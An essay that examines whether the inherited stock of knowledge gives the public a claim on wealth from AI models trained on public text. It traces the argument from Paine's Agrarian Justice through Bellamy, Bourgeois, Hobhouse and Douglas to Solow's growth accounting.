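# Does the social inheritance of knowledge give the public a claim on AI-generated wealth?

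## The argument and the terms it depends on

The inheritance argument holds that the public has a claim on a large share of the income a modern economy produces, because most of that income depends on the social inheritance. This is the stock of knowledge, techniques, language and institutions that each generation receives from earlier ones without paying for it. Writers have made versions of the argument since 1797, at first about land and later about knowledge, and in the 2020s some have applied it to artificial intelligence.

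Suppose a company trains a language model, a computer program that produces text, on several centuries of digitised writing and sells the use of it. One of its customers discovers that her family's writing is in the training data. Her grandmother wrote a school chemistry textbook. Her grandfather's letters are in a local archive's online collection, and in retirement he posted several hundred answers on a radio repair forum. Both are dead, and she wrote none of it herself. The company could have left out all of her family's writing without any customer noticing, but it could not have trained the model if it had left out everybody's. What does the company owe her?

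Copyright answers a small part of this. If the textbook is still in copyright, the rights holder may have a legal complaint. But copyright protects a work's wording and not its ideas, belongs to particular holders, and expires. The inheritance argument is about the chemistry, which the grandmother did not discover either. The company also could not have asked everyone first. *AI and The Enclosure of the Scientific Commons* (2026) points out that a film producer can talk to the estate of Sir Arthur Conan Doyle, but nobody can poll everyone whose writing is on the internet. It also contrasts the trillions of dollars in revenue that AI companies hope for with the low billions now going to the people whose work they used, most of it from a single settlement of about $1.5 billion over books.

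### How the text gets into the model

To train a language model, developers first collect an enormous body of text, much of it from the digital commons, the freely accessible text, images, code and data online, which people largely produced without pay. A training program then feeds the model a passage, has it predict the next word, and adjusts the model's internal numbers, which may run to hundreds of billions, to make the right word slightly more likely. After trillions of predictions, the numbers encode a good deal of grammar, fact and reasoning, because all of these help predict text. The model can reproduce some passages word for word, but it does not store all the text it was trained on.

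At this point the model can continue any passage but is not much use as an assistant, so it goes through a second stage of training. Paid staff write sample answers and rank the model's attempts, and in mathematics and programming, software can often check whether an answer is right. Each round of feedback makes the successful kinds of answer more likely. This stage requires paid labour and computing power and draws less directly on public text, which is one reason people disagree about how much of a finished model's worth to credit to the grandmother's generation.

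### The argument in five steps

1. Most income depends on knowledge that no living person made.
2. Nobody has an exclusive title to what comes from something he or she did not make.
3. That knowledge comes down to everyone in common.
4. So the public has a claim on part of the income.
5. AI draws on the inheritance more directly than anything before it, so the claim on AI-generated wealth is especially strong.

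"Depends", in step 1, can mean two things. It can mean that without the inherited knowledge the income would vanish, which is plainly true of nearly every modern wage. It can also mean that some measurable share of the income is due to the knowledge, and this is much harder to establish. A concert needs a pianist and a piano. Take away either and the ticket money drops to zero, so by this test each accounts for all of it, and the test offers no way of dividing the takings. When Alperovitz and Daly (2008), in *Unjust Deserts*, credit up to 90 percent of private earnings to the common inheritance, they need a rule of division, and so does anyone who wants the public's claim to have a size. The step also speaks only of the dead. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*, separate the historical stock of knowledge from what researchers, teachers and engineers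 add to it today, and give each its own argument. (Both work at Google DeepMind, an AI developer, though they write in their own names.)

The argument's moral force depends mostly on step 2, which denies exclusive title. If hundreds of people build a dam, nobody thinks it belongs to the one who lays the last brick. Critics of strong patents and copyrights say an inventor's claim to her invention is like the bricklayer's claim to the dam, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intellectual Property* entry explains. The opposing tradition goes back to the seventeenth-century philosopher John Locke, who held that a person comes to own an unowned thing by working on it, provided that "enough and as good" remains for others. Someone who drinks from a river, for example, leaves practically as much for everyone else.

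Knowledge meets Locke's condition better than any river does because it is non-rival, meaning that one person can use it without leaving less for others. The company that trained on the chemistry textbook left it available to everyone else. Critics of intellectual property often cite this feature, since it seems perverse to restrict what everyone could use without depriving anyone else. But it helps the company's case at least as much. If the company's use of the inheritance took nothing from anybody, it is fair to ask what loss it has to compensate for.

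People who deny exclusive title also tend to shift between claims about desert and claims about entitlement. Desert is what a person merits because of what they did or contributed. Entitlement is a right to hold something because of how one acquired it, whether or not one deserves it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desert* entry gives the example of a man with two grandchildren, one vicious and rich, the other kind and poor. He leaves everything to the vicious one, who is then entitled to the fortune without deserving it, while the kind one may deserve some of it but is entitled to none. The entry uses "entitlement" a little more narrowly, for rights under existing laws and rules.

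The libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick built his theory on this gap between deserving something and being entitled to it. Grant Babcock, a former editor at Libertarianism.org, says Nozick's strategy was to shift the discussion from desert to entitlement. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises the theory, a holding is just if the holder properly acquired it when it was unowned or received it through a legitimate transfer, and justice otherwise requires only that someone put past violations right. Nozick could therefore agree that a billionaire does not deserve a billion and still hold that the billionaire is entitled to it, provided it was justly acquired. To answer him, the inheritance argument has to find a fault in how the wealth was acquired.

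Step 3 needs "in common" to mean that everyone owns the stock of knowledge jointly, so that whoever profits from it must answer to the other owners. If the knowledge is merely unowned, like fish in the open sea, anyone may take from it and keep the result. The American writer Lysander Spooner attacked the idea of joint ownership in 1855, arguing that ideas come from the labour of individuals and that society gains no title to them merely by getting to know them. A defender can reply that those individuals inherited most of their ideas from other people. This reply weakens the case for private title, but it doesn't establish the public's title. The step must also say who "everyone" is. Chemistry came from many countries, and the premises don't limit the claim to any one of them, but a national tax applies only within one country.

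The public claim in step 4 does not follow from "this is not wholly yours". It needs a positive ground, and the part after next considers four candidates. The debt must also still be outstanding. One reply, recorded in the encyclopedia's entry on intellectual property, is that people have already paid for the collective wisdom by paying for education. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh accept that technology companies pay a good deal back in wages, taxes and purchases, but doubt that the payment reaches contributors widely or fairly. Finally, someone has to collect the debt. Mark Engler, reviewing Alperovitz and Daly's book in The Nation's *Spreading the Wealth*, observed that Einstein and Newton are no longer alive to collect their share, which leaves the state to do it.

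Step 5, on AI's special position, depends on a factual claim that AI draws on the inheritance more directly than, say, the steam engine did, and a moral claim that this directness matters. Large models could not exist without the public body of text, as *Should AI Become an Intergenerational Civil Right?* (2025) stresses, but the steam engine could not have existed without inherited metallurgy either. Such dependence alone therefore does not set AI apart.

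### Claims, gifts and shares

A claim is something a person can demand. Withholding it wrongs that person, whereas withholding a gift is at worst ungenerous. The *Justice* entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says, "We demand justice, but we beg for charity", and adds that people may generally enforce what justice requires. Thomas Paine, in *Agrarian Justice* (1797), proposed cash payments to rich and poor alike and insisted that "it is a right, and not a charity". A company that offers a free version of its model out of goodwill can withdraw it next year, choose who gets it and expect some thanks. It could do none of this if it were paying a debt, and its creditors would not have to show that they were poor.

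A claim to some share is much weaker than a claim to an equal share, but people who argue for the first often sound as if they had established the second. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh hold that everyone has a claim to benefit materially from advanced technology. They allow that some people may have a larger claim than others, but reject a right to exclusive benefit. Paine wanted equality in the earth, which nobody made, but thought it impossible in property that people had made, because people never contribute in the same proportion. Knowledge doesn't fit well into either of his categories. No living person made most of it, as with land, but people did make it, and some contributed far more than others.

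The public's claim could also be for access to AI instead of money. *Should AI Become an Intergenerational Civil Right?* takes the public library as its model and argues that everyone should be able to use AI systems, whether or not they can pay.

### Four grounds for a public claim

Suppose the company has $10 billion left in a year after all its costs, and consider three people. The customer is comfortably off and contributed nothing herself. A retired engineer posted four thousand unpaid answers to programming questions, all of them now in the training data. A farmer in Malawi has never been online and cannot always afford enough food.

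If the claim rests on common ownership, all three are part-owners of the inheritance and have equal claims, regardless of what they did or what they need. The company and anyone else who makes heavy use of the stock pay for the common part and keep the value that their own work added. Paine's charge on landowners worked like this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes a similar view to Henry George and Hillel Steiner, that people who take more than an equal share of natural resources owe the others compensation. The amount is hard to set for knowledge. A field commands a rent because two people cannot plough it at once, but any number of people can use algebra at once, so it commands none. If the company must pay what its use of the common resource would fetch on a market, it pays nothing. If it must pay a share of what it earned by that use, someone has to separate the contribution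 of the common resource from the company's own, which is the division that could not be made between the pianist and the piano.

Desert gives quite different results. The engineer has a good case, as do the company's staff and investors, each in proportion to a contribution that nobody can measure well. The farmer has little or no case unless indirect contributions count, as they do for Gabriel and Kasirzadeh, who include miners, teachers and taxpayers. The customer has no case. Her grandparents may have deserved something, but on the usual view people deserve things for what they themselves are responsible for, and she is not responsible for her grandmother's textbook. There are exceptions, such as victims who deserve compensation, but nobody has injured her. Desert can also leave it unclear who should pay. The encyclopedia's example is an old McDonald's slogan, "You deserve a break today",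 which leaves out who should provide the break. The engineer's claim might be against the company or against the many programmers who used his answers for free.

Reciprocity is the duty to make a fair return for benefits that come from others' efforts, so it falls on whoever received them. The company deliberately took a great deal. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh think this is enough to answer Nozick, who denied that people must pay for a public good merely because it happens to benefit them. But the grandparents can no longer be repaid. The usual solution is indirect reciprocity, which *Asymmetrical Reciprocity in Intergenerational Justice* describes as A giving to B, and B giving "back" to C. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intergenerational Justice* entry notes that, on such conceptions, the first contributor need not be among the final beneficiaries. The company therefore owes those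 who come after something in fair proportion to what it received, and it might make this return by publishing research or funding schools as well as in cash. Our three people gain as members of the public, and none of them has a personal claim. The customer is a debtor too, because she also earns her living with inherited knowledge.

If the claim rests on need or equality, the source of the wealth doesn't matter. The farmer comes first and the customer gets nothing. Payments continue until the farmer has enough or, if equality is the aim, until the gap closes. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the familiar starting point, that no one deserves the family they come from or their innate abilities. Whoever can afford to pay should pay, most likely through a government's taxes, so an AI company would owe the same as an equally profitable supermarket chain. Many readers will find this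 the most persuasive of the four grounds. It doesn't depend on the inheritance argument, since the answer would be the same if the company's own staff had written all the training text. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh accordingly treat human rights, the luck of birthplace and the justice of the world economy as separate arguments from the one about knowledge.

### Where the money arises

The example assumed that the $10 billion went to the company that trained the model. Real AI-generated wealth includes profits, share values and wider gains in output, and it is spread along a chain. Chip makers design and manufacture the processors. Cloud firms buy the processors and rent out computing time. Model developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic use that time to train and run their models, and sell access by subscription or by the amount of text processed. Other firms build the models into their own products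 and offices. Consumers, at the end of the chain, pay a monthly fee or nothing. Some companies appear at several points. Google, for example, designs chips, runs a cloud business and trains models.

Who ends up with the gains from AI depends largely on economic rent, which is income above what is needed to bring a resource or an effort into use. A singer who would perform for $1,000 and gets $50,000 earns a rent of $49,000. A tax on the $49,000 would, in principle, leave her still willing to sing, which is why people who want to fund public payments are interested in taxing rents. Rents arise where something is scarce and rivals cannot quickly supply it. If only one firm can make the fastest chips, it can charge far above its costs and collect much of what AI developers would otherwise have earned. If several developers sell similar models, competition pushes prices down towards cost, and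 the gain passes to the firms that use the models. If those firms also compete hard, it passes to their customers. A profits tax will not reach the benefit to someone who gets an hour of decent legal advice for free, because that benefit is not part of any company's profits.

Part of what developers earn from a model above its running costs is the return needed to get it trained, since nobody would have paid for the training without expecting those earnings. Once the model exists, it is easy to mistake all of these earnings for rent.

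The AI supply chain complicates the inheritance argument because the firm that used the inherited writing may not be the firm that makes the money. The developer trained its models on that writing and may be running at a loss. The chip maker didn't need the writing, though it relied on a great deal of inherited physics, and it may be earning the largest profit. The opening premise, about "most income", suggests that the public's claim follows the income. It would then fall on whichever firm controls the scarce resource that year, and not on AI developers in particular. The final step suggests that the claim follows direct use of the inheritance, so it would fall on developers even if they have no profits to share.

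## 1797 to the 1930s: from common land to inherited knowledge

Writers have disagreed from the start about whether the public has a claim on one particular resource or on wealth of every kind. Paine took both positions in his pamphlet *Agrarian Justice*, which he wrote in the winter of 1795–96. He decided to publish it after reading of a bishop's sermon on the wisdom and goodness of God in having made both rich and poor. Paine answered that God made only male and female, and gave them the earth for their inheritance.

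### Paine's two arguments

Paine argued that the earth in its natural state was the common property of the human race, and that everyone would have been born a part-owner of it. Cultivation ended this because improvements, such as draining a marsh, cannot be separated from the land, so owning the improvement came to mean owning the land as well. Paine thought farmers had a right to what they had added but owed the community a ground-rent for the land itself. Because nobody had ever paid this rent, he argued, more than half the inhabitants of every nation had lost their inheritance without compensation. He did not blame the present owners, unless they opposed reform, and he did not want to divide up the land. He chose the title *Agrarian Justice* to distinguish his plan from "agrarian law", the name for schemes to divide up land.

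His standard for compensation was that nobody born into civilised society should be worse off than if they had been born before it began. He thought millions of Europeans were worse off by this standard than the Indians of North America. He therefore proposed a national fund that would pay everyone £15 at 21 and £10 a year from the age of 50. A couple's two payments of £15 would be enough to buy a cow and some tools.

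Paine based his figures for England on the prime minister's estimate of the national capital, £1,300 million. He assumed that property changes hands by death about once in thirty years, so some £43 million would pass to heirs each year. A levy of 10 percent on the £30 million going to direct heirs, and an average of 20 percent on the rest, would raise about £5.67 million. Pensions for 400,000 older people would take £4 million, and payments to 90,000 young adults £1.35 million, assuming that a tenth of those eligible declined the money. The remainder would support younger people who were blind or lame. Paine justified the 10 percent rate only by saying that the natural inheritance could not fairly be put at more or less than a tenth of the property. The rate fits his remark that cultivation had made the earth ten times more valuable, but he did not derive it from that.

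The levy applied to everything in the estate, including goods and money, which Paine's argument about land did not cover. For these, he argued that a man who had an island or a continent to himself could not become rich. Whatever a man accumulates beyond what his own hands produce comes from living in society, so he owes part of it back, "on every principle of justice, of gratitude, and of civilization". Paine added that much personal wealth came from paying labourers too little, and that a common fund could keep the wages they should have received for their old age.

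Only this argument from society carries over easily to knowledge. The land argument depends on two facts, that nobody made the earth and that fencing a field keeps everyone else out. People made calculus, and because it is non-rival, an insurer can use it without depriving anyone else of it. The land argument can still apply where somebody shuts others out, through a patent or by owning the only machines that can put the knowledge to use. Some writers in the 2020s have extended the land argument to AI training data.

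The argument from society does not depend on either fact. Its test is whether a person cut off from everyone else could have made the money, and the answer is the same for a miller and a banker. Its weakness is that it does not establish how much is owed. Paine held that the whole of a fortune came from society and that its owner owed back a part, but his figure of a tenth comes from the land argument. He also had in mind the contributions of the living at least as much as those of the dead, since a man alone on a continent lacks customers and hired workers as well as inherited techniques.

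### Value that the owner did not make

Most nineteenth-century versions of the claim were still about land, but the reasoning behind them changed. A field on the edge of a growing town becomes more valuable while its owner does nothing. In *Principles of Political Economy* (1848), the philosopher and economist John Stuart Mill described landlords as growing richer in their sleep. He proposed to value all the land in the country, leave owners its value at that date, and tax any later increase, which people came to call the unearned increment. Paine had objected that nobody made the earth, whereas Mill was concerned with value that people other than the landlord had created by settling nearby, trading and building roads. This is much closer to the case of knowledge. The Scottish philosopher Patrick Edward Dove had drawn the connection by 1854, in a passage that Alperovitz and Daly quote, arguing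 that giving rent to the community would "secure to every laborer his share of the previous labors of the community".

The American journalist Henry George went further than Mill in *Progress and Poverty* (1879). He believed that rent absorbs the gains from invention. If a new reaper doubles what a farmhand can harvest, farmers will bid against each other for land until the gain goes to the landowners. George therefore wanted to tax away the entire rent of bare land, including the part that Mill would have left alone, and abolish all other taxes. Landowners would receive no compensation, but they would keep their title deeds and buildings. George did not otherwise oppose business, and according to The Nation, trade unionists complained that he looked only at land.

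George's view of knowledge is awkward for the inheritance argument. He opposed patents because he thought discovery could give no right of ownership, since whatever people discover was already there. He concluded that everyone should be free to use a discovery, but not that those who use it owe others anything.

The economist John Bates Clark then used part of George's theory against him. George had said that wages depend on what a worker could earn on the best land still open to anyone. Clark generalised this into the claim that each worker receives the marginal product of labour, the extra output one more worker brings, and that workers therefore deserve what employers pay them. If he was right, there is no inherited surplus to share. Alperovitz and Daly cite Walter Adriance's 1914 reply that Clark credited none of the marginal product to the cooperation of the rest of the group. When a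 mill takes on a tenth weaver and gets twenty more yards of cloth a day, those yards also depend on the looms, the other nine weavers and several centuries of practice. The owner can therefore use the twenty yards to work out what it is worth paying her, but not what she deserves.

### Nine parts to one

Bellamy's novel *Looking Backward*, published in January 1888, made the inheritance of knowledge central to the argument. In it, a rich Bostonian named Julian West falls asleep in 1887 and wakes in the year 2000, when the nation runs all industry. The book sold fewer than ten thousand copies in its first year and then hundreds of thousands, and a political movement formed to bring about the system it described.

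In *Looking Backward*, West learns that disabled people who produce nothing receive the same income as the best workers, and he asks how they can claim it as a right. His host, Dr Leete, asks him how his contemporaries produced so much more than "savages" could. Leete's answer is that they had inherited the knowledge and machinery of the human race, which counted for "nine parts to one contributed by yourself" in the value of whatever they made. He argues that the disabled were co-heirs to this inheritance, so anyone who gave them crusts and called it charity had first robbed them of their share.

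Bellamy offers no calculation for the nine parts, though the economist Herbert Simon arrived at the same proportion in 2000. Even if the figure is right, it does not fully justify Leete's equal incomes. Suppose a strong worker produces output worth 100, a weaker one produces 60, and a third person cannot work. Nine-tenths of the total is 144, which gives each of the three co-heirs 48. The two workers also keep the remaining tenth of their own output, so the three incomes are 58, 54 and 48. That is far more equal than 100, 60 and nothing, but Leete's society would pay each person 53 and a third.

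He closes the remaining gap with a separate principle, that all who do their best are equally deserving, however much or little they achieve. He also says that people are entitled to a living because they belong to the human family, which would be true even if the inheritance were worth nothing. In return, everyone who can work must serve in an "industrial army", where the better workers earn rank and badges instead of extra pay. A man who persistently refuses is kept in solitary confinement on bread and water until he gives in.

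Peter Kropotkin, a Russian prince and the leading theorist of anarchist communism, started from the same fact and drew a more drastic conclusion. He argued from particular cases in *The Conquest of Bread*, first published in French in 1892. James Watt's steam engine might have stayed an idea if he had not found skilled workmen at Soho, near Birmingham, to build it properly. Generations of nameless workers added the small improvements without which a machine is useless. A great Paris warehouse would be worth little if it stood anywhere else. If the descendants of the man who built the first lace-making machine walked into a Nottingham factory and claimed it, the owners would have them driven off. These descendants have no better claim than anybody else on Kropotkin's own principle, and he uses them only to show that the present owners have no better claim either.

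Kropotkin argued that because nobody can work out how much each person contributed to the world's wealth, no one may claim any part of it as their own: "All belongs to all." He thought the people should take over land, houses and factories directly, without a state, and that everyone who does a fair share of the work should have what they need. He attacked the socialists of his day, whom he called collectivists, for wanting to keep wages after abolishing capitalists.

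Kropotkin moves too quickly from the claim that nobody can measure the shares to the claim that there are none. Flatmates who have lost track of who paid for the furniture could split it evenly, or each keep what is in their own room, without deciding that nobody had bought it. Kropotkin does establish that claims to an exact private share are as doubtful as claims to an exact public one.

### A debt from birth

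Léon Bourgeois, a French politician of the republican left who was prime minister in 1895 and 1896, faced the same problem of measurement and reached a much milder conclusion. In *Solidarité* (1896, enlarged in 1902), he sought a position above the quarrel between economists who saw no public share in private property and socialists who wanted the state to direct the economy. He held that only people have rights and duties, not society as a separate being, so whatever a person owes to "society" is owed to other people.

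Bourgeois wrote that a child is born a debtor. Its food comes from plants and animals that people have bred over centuries. Its first words carry ideas from countless ancestors. Later it uses books, and tools that an unknown number of people worked to make light and easy to use. The debt grows through life with each further use of what earlier generations built.

The people to whom this debt was first due are dead, but Bourgeois replied that they had saved up their treasure for all who would come after, not for any one generation or group. He compared each generation to a person with the lifelong use of an estate, who may live off it but has to pass it on intact. Because every past generation added something, each must also add to what it passes on. In his view, a living person therefore owes contemporaries a fair return for the services they provide, and owes those who come later a contribution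 to progress.

Critics of the time objected that nobody had agreed to any of this. Jean-Jacques Rousseau had based political obligation on a social contract in the eighteenth century, and Bourgeois himself said that the theory had failed because no such agreement ever took place. At a congress on social education in 1900, he conceded that nobody had consented beforehand, or could have. But French civil law already recognised obligations without an agreement, known as quasi-contracts. Someone who receives a payment by mistake has to return it. When one co-owner manages a shared property without instructions from the rest, they all acquire duties to each other. Bourgeois defined a quasi-contract as a contract to which the parties consent in retrospect, and said that the law should fill in the terms they would have accepted beforehand if they had all been free and equal.

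Bourgeois's legal examples are a better reply than they may look, because they do not depend on acceptance. His other argument, that people tacitly accept society by staying in it, is weak, since he insisted elsewhere that nobody can leave. But the legal examples do depend on somebody having lost or spent money, as the person who paid by mistake has, and the neighbour who repairs an absent man's roof. Nobody loses anything when a child learns to count. Bourgeois can supply a creditor only by treating past generations as having left a bequest to all future ones, and they made no such bequest. In 1974, Nozick revived the philosophical question of whether people must pay for benefits they never asked for.

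Another objection was that no one could work out who owed what. Bourgeois agreed that it was practically impossible to separate a person's own contribution from everyone else's. As a result, he argued, the rich unknowingly defend as their right what is partly a misappropriation that nobody can prove, and the poor feel cheated but cannot say by how much. He proposed that everyone pay in advance, to all in common, by supporting institutions that all could use. These would provide free education for as long as a pupil can benefit from it, a living for children and invalids, and mutual insurance against illness, accident, unemployment and old age. He also favoured profit-sharing, because an employer's capital is partly the accumulated work of others. He did not want to level incomes, and the contract did not cover natural inequalities of health and talent.

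Bourgeois held that a person who has paid his social debt is free to make whatever bargains he likes and keep the proceeds. He compared this to a company that settles its debts before declaring a dividend, since the shareholders give up nothing that was theirs. *Social debt and the quasi-contract* (Chassagnon, Chapas and Haned, 2026) therefore describes his doctrine as a form of liberal solidarity. Defalvard, in *The Léon Bourgeois problem raised by his solidarism and his solution*, objects that readers who stop at the debt and the quasi-contract miss the importance Bourgeois gave to social education elsewhere in his work. The 1900 speech supports this objection, since Bourgeois ended it by calling the social problem a problem of education.

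Lawyers had a more basic complaint, that a rule of conduct cannot rest on a bare fact. People do depend on one another, but there are plenty of facts we ought to resist. The jurist Léon Duguit took this up in a lecture that the *Revue générale du droit* (2015) has republished as part of *Souveraineté et liberté*. He thought the criticism would be correct if the solidarists meant a moral duty in the strict sense, but that they did not. This defence suits Duguit's own theory, in which a social rule is whatever a group must enforce to hold together. It suits Bourgeois less well, because he did call the debt a matter of morality and justice. Bourgeois had included people's desire for justice among his facts, along with their dependence on each other. He considered a bargain just if either party could change places with the other without losing by it. His choice of remedies depends mostly on that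 test, and people who had inherited nothing might still use it to agree on sickness insurance.

### Who gets the use of the common stock

"On the Nature of Capital" (1908), by the American economist Thorstein Veblen, used inherited knowledge to explain profit. Every community, he argued, holds a joint stock of technical knowledge that no individual could have created or could maintain alone. A band of foragers that lost its baskets and digging sticks could soon make more, but without its knowledge of seasons and edible plants it would starve. While tools are cheap, anyone can draw on the joint stock. Once production requires mills and railways, only people with access to such equipment can use what the community knows, and the equipment's owners can charge for that access. On this account, a machine's apparent productivity is largely the productivity of common knowledge, which the machine's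 owner has cornered.

Veblen thereby explained how people could be shut out of using shared knowledge, which extending the land argument to knowledge had left unexplained. Even if everyone knows how a steel mill works, a steelworker cannot use that knowledge without a mill. Veblen proposed no remedy in 1908. In *The Engineers and the Price System* (1921) he speculated about engineers taking over industry from absentee owners, though he was not confident that they would.

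The British sociologist L. T. Hobhouse used similar facts to defend taxation. In *Liberalism* (1911), he wrote that a businessman who believes he made his fortune unaided has not considered the public order, transport, skilled workers and inventions that were already in place. Hobhouse argued that society was a partner in making the fortune, so a tax that recovers society's share takes nothing that belongs to the businessman. He thought taxes should fall on all wealth that does not come from the efforts of living individuals, and had in mind land values, inheritances and very large incomes. He doubted that anyone's personal work was worth much more than £5,000 a year, a great deal of money at the time, and thought that steep taxes above that point would discourage nothing useful. He wanted the state to use the proceeds to make sure that people could earn a decent living and to support those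 who were too old or ill to do so.

Hobhouse thus had a rule for dividing wealth between individuals and society, which Paine had lacked. People keep whatever reward is needed to get them to do the work, and the rest belongs to society. This is close to a tax on economic rent. The rule is workable because it depends only on what pay would be enough, not on who caused what. For the same reason, it is only weakly connected to social inheritance. A singer's fee may contain a large rent because she has a rare voice, which earlier generations did little to provide.

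Veblen and Hobhouse were both writing about rich men, but people who were not radicals also accepted the premise. Andrew Carnegie, who had made one of the largest fortunes in America from steel, approved of taxing large estates at death because he believed their wealth came chiefly from the community.

### Dividends for everybody

After the First World War, the British engineer C. H. Douglas proposed paying the inheritance out in cash. While working on the accounts of an aircraft factory, he had noticed that the wages, salaries and dividends it paid each week came to less than the prices of the goods it produced. In *Economic Democracy* (1920) and *Social Credit* (1924), he generalised this into a theory that people could never afford everything industry produced. He also argued that labour and capital counted for less and less in production compared with the "cultural inheritance" of accumulated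 technique. Because he held that this inheritance belonged to the whole community, he wanted the government to pay every citizen an equal national dividend, whether or not they worked, funded by new credit instead of taxes.

Economists rightly rejected the theory of a permanent shortage of purchasing power. The money a factory pays its suppliers becomes wages and profits at the suppliers' own firms, so there is no automatic gap for new credit to fill, and a large dividend paid for with new credit could simply raise prices. This objection does not affect the argument about inheritance, which concerns who should receive income, not how a government should finance the payments. A party that adopted Douglas's ideas as its programme won the 1935 election in the Canadian province of Alberta after promising every adult $25 a month, but it never paid the monthly dividend.

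The English socialist G. D. H. Cole separated the dividend from Douglas's monetary theory. In *Principles of Economic Planning* (1935), he proposed that people in a planned economy receive both pay for work and a "social dividend" that the state would pay to every citizen. The dividend recognised each person's claim to share in a common heritage of productive power. Cole wanted it to become large enough to meet basic needs, with pay for work as an added incentive. He later said that the citizens' share should come out first and the balance should go to reward current work.

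### Owners, debtors and the order of payment

The writers who proposed schemes for sharing the wealth disagreed about what gives the public its claim, how to divide the proceeds, and what happens to the people now doing the work.

| Writer | Ground of the claim | Who gets what | What living workers keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paine | Common ownership of land; a debt to society for other wealth | Equal sums at 21 and from 50 | Everything in life, about nine-tenths at death |
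| George | Common ownership of land | Public spending for all | All wages, and all returns on capital |
| Bellamy | Joint inheritance | Equal incomes | No prior claim |
| Kropotkin | Common ownership of everything | According to need | No prior claim |
| Bourgeois | Debt | Schooling and insurance for all, a living for those who cannot earn one | Whatever remains after the debt |
| Hobhouse | Society's part in producing wealth | Decent conditions for all, support for those in need | The reward needed to call forth their work |
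| Douglas | Common inheritance | Equal dividend | Wages on top of the dividend |
| Cole | Common inheritance | Equal dividend, rising to cover basic needs | The balance after the dividend |

The choice between ownership and debt affects how long payments last and how they are divided. Co-owners collect as long as the property yields anything, and if the yield doubles, so does the amount they receive. A debtor who has paid owes nothing more unless he borrows again. Bellamy, Douglas and Cole all derive equal shares from common ownership. Kropotkin also began with common ownership but distributed by need, which he could do only because he had abandoned shares altogether. Bourgeois's debt, by contrast, can be repaid in services that some people will use much more than others.

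Who is paid first matters most when nobody knows how large the inherited part is. Hobhouse first gives workers whatever reward is needed to get the work done and leaves the rest to the public, so the public loses if he sets that reward too high. Cole takes the public's share first, so workers lose if he overestimates the inheritance. If their pay then falls too low, some will stop working and the dividend will shrink too. George avoids the difficulty by claiming only land rent, which a valuer can estimate, and leaving knowledge out.

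The cash schemes were all national. Paine wanted separate funds for France and England, and Douglas's dividend went only to the nation's citizens. Bourgeois wrote of a debt to all human beings but proposed institutions that only a national legislature could set up. Bellamy's Leete calls production a partnership "as large as the nation, as large as humanity", without distinguishing between the two. Under Douglas's scheme, a British miner would have received income derived partly from Indian numerals and Chinese papermaking, while a miner in Bengal would have received nothing.

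## 1957 to 2008: how much income economists trace to inherited knowledge

Bellamy's nine parts to one was a guess in a novel, and neither Hobhouse nor Cole had a way to measure the inherited part of income. In the 1950s economists estimated how much of the growth in American output came from more machines and more hours of work, and found that most of it came from neither. Over the next fifty years several writers treated this result as a measurement of the social inheritance, and usually arrived at a figure of about 90 percent.

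### How growth accounting works

The method starts from a production function, a formula that relates a country's output to what goes into producing it. The usual one is

Y = A K^a L^(1-a)

Here Y is output, K is capital (machines, buildings and other equipment) and L is hours of labour. The exponent a is between 0 and 1 and measures how strongly output responds to capital. The factor A stands for everything else that affects how much people produce with their capital and labour. If A doubles, the same workers with the same machines produce twice as much.

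Statisticians can measure output, capital and hours, at least roughly, but nobody can observe A, so economists work it out from the rest. For small changes, the formula turns into an addition:

growth of Y = growth of A + a × growth of K + (1 − a) × growth of L

They still need a value for a. If firms compete, they keep buying machines and hiring workers until the last of each brings in just what it costs. Then a equals the share of national income that goes to the owners of capital, which is a published figure. This is Clark's theory of pay again, used here only to measure a, not to judge what anyone deserves.

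Suppose output grows by 3 percent in one year, capital by 3 percent and hours worked by 1 percent, and capital's owners receive a third of income. Capital then accounts for 1 point of the growth and labour for two thirds of a point. The remaining one and a third points are the growth of A. Economists call this remainder the residual. Because they calculate it by subtraction, it also includes any errors in the other figures.

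### Seven eighths

Robert Solow, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, applied the method to the United States from 1909 to 1949 in *Technical Change and the Aggregate Production Function* (1957). He left out farming and government. For each year he collected output per hour of work, capital per hour of work, and the share of income that went to owners of property. He had no record of how many machines stood idle during the Depression, so he assumed the idle proportion of capital equaled the unemployment rate.

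Output per hour roughly doubled over the forty years, from 62 cents to $1.275 in constant prices, or about 1.8 percent a year. Capital per hour grew by only about 0.7 percent a year. Since owners of property received about a third of income, the extra capital explains a little over 0.2 percentage points of the 1.8, and the unexplained seven eighths is the residual.

Economists had come across the residual by 1937, as *Why Was Rate and Direction So Important?* recounts, but they disagreed about how to interpret it. Solow could place it in a simple model of growth that he had published in 1956. But the model took the growth of A as given and did not explain its source.

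The residual accounts for a smaller share of income than of growth. An hour's work in America produced 62 cents in 1909 and $1.275 in 1949. The residual accounts for seven eighths of that 65-cent increase, or 57 cents, which is about 45 percent of output in 1949. The first 62 cents also depended on earlier knowledge, but Solow's figures start in 1909, so we can't tell from them how much.

Over a longer period, growth accounts for more of current output, so the residual's share of growth and its share of output move closer together. Daly, in *The Rich Are Hogging Our Common Inheritance*, an extract from his book with Alperovitz, reports that American output per hour has risen about fifteenfold since 1870. If the residual made up seven eighths of that growth throughout, workers with today's equipment and the A of 1870 would produce a little under a tenth of what they do now. Daly himself relies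 on the economist William Baumol, who estimated that innovation since 1870 contributed nearly 90 percent of current output. This figure is close to Solow's partly by coincidence, since Solow's is a share of growth and Baumol's is a share of output. Daly moves from one to the other within a few lines, then asks what follows if "most of what we have today" is an inheritance.

The residual also contains much besides knowledge. Solow warned that he was using "technical change" as shorthand for any shift in the production function, including slowdowns, speed-ups and a better educated workforce. Moses Abramovitz, who had found a similar result in 1956, called the residual a measure of our ignorance about the causes of growth. Dale Jorgenson and Zvi Griliches argued in 1967 that the residual would almost disappear if economists properly measured the quality of labour and capital, though they moderated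 this claim after a long dispute with the growth accountant Edward Denison.

Some of these other ingredients belong to the social inheritance, since it includes institutions and schools as well as techniques, but others do not. A student who spends four years at college gives up four years' wages, and an engineer who improved a turbine in 1938 was probably still alive in 1949. The residual combines these people's efforts with the knowledge inherited from Newton.

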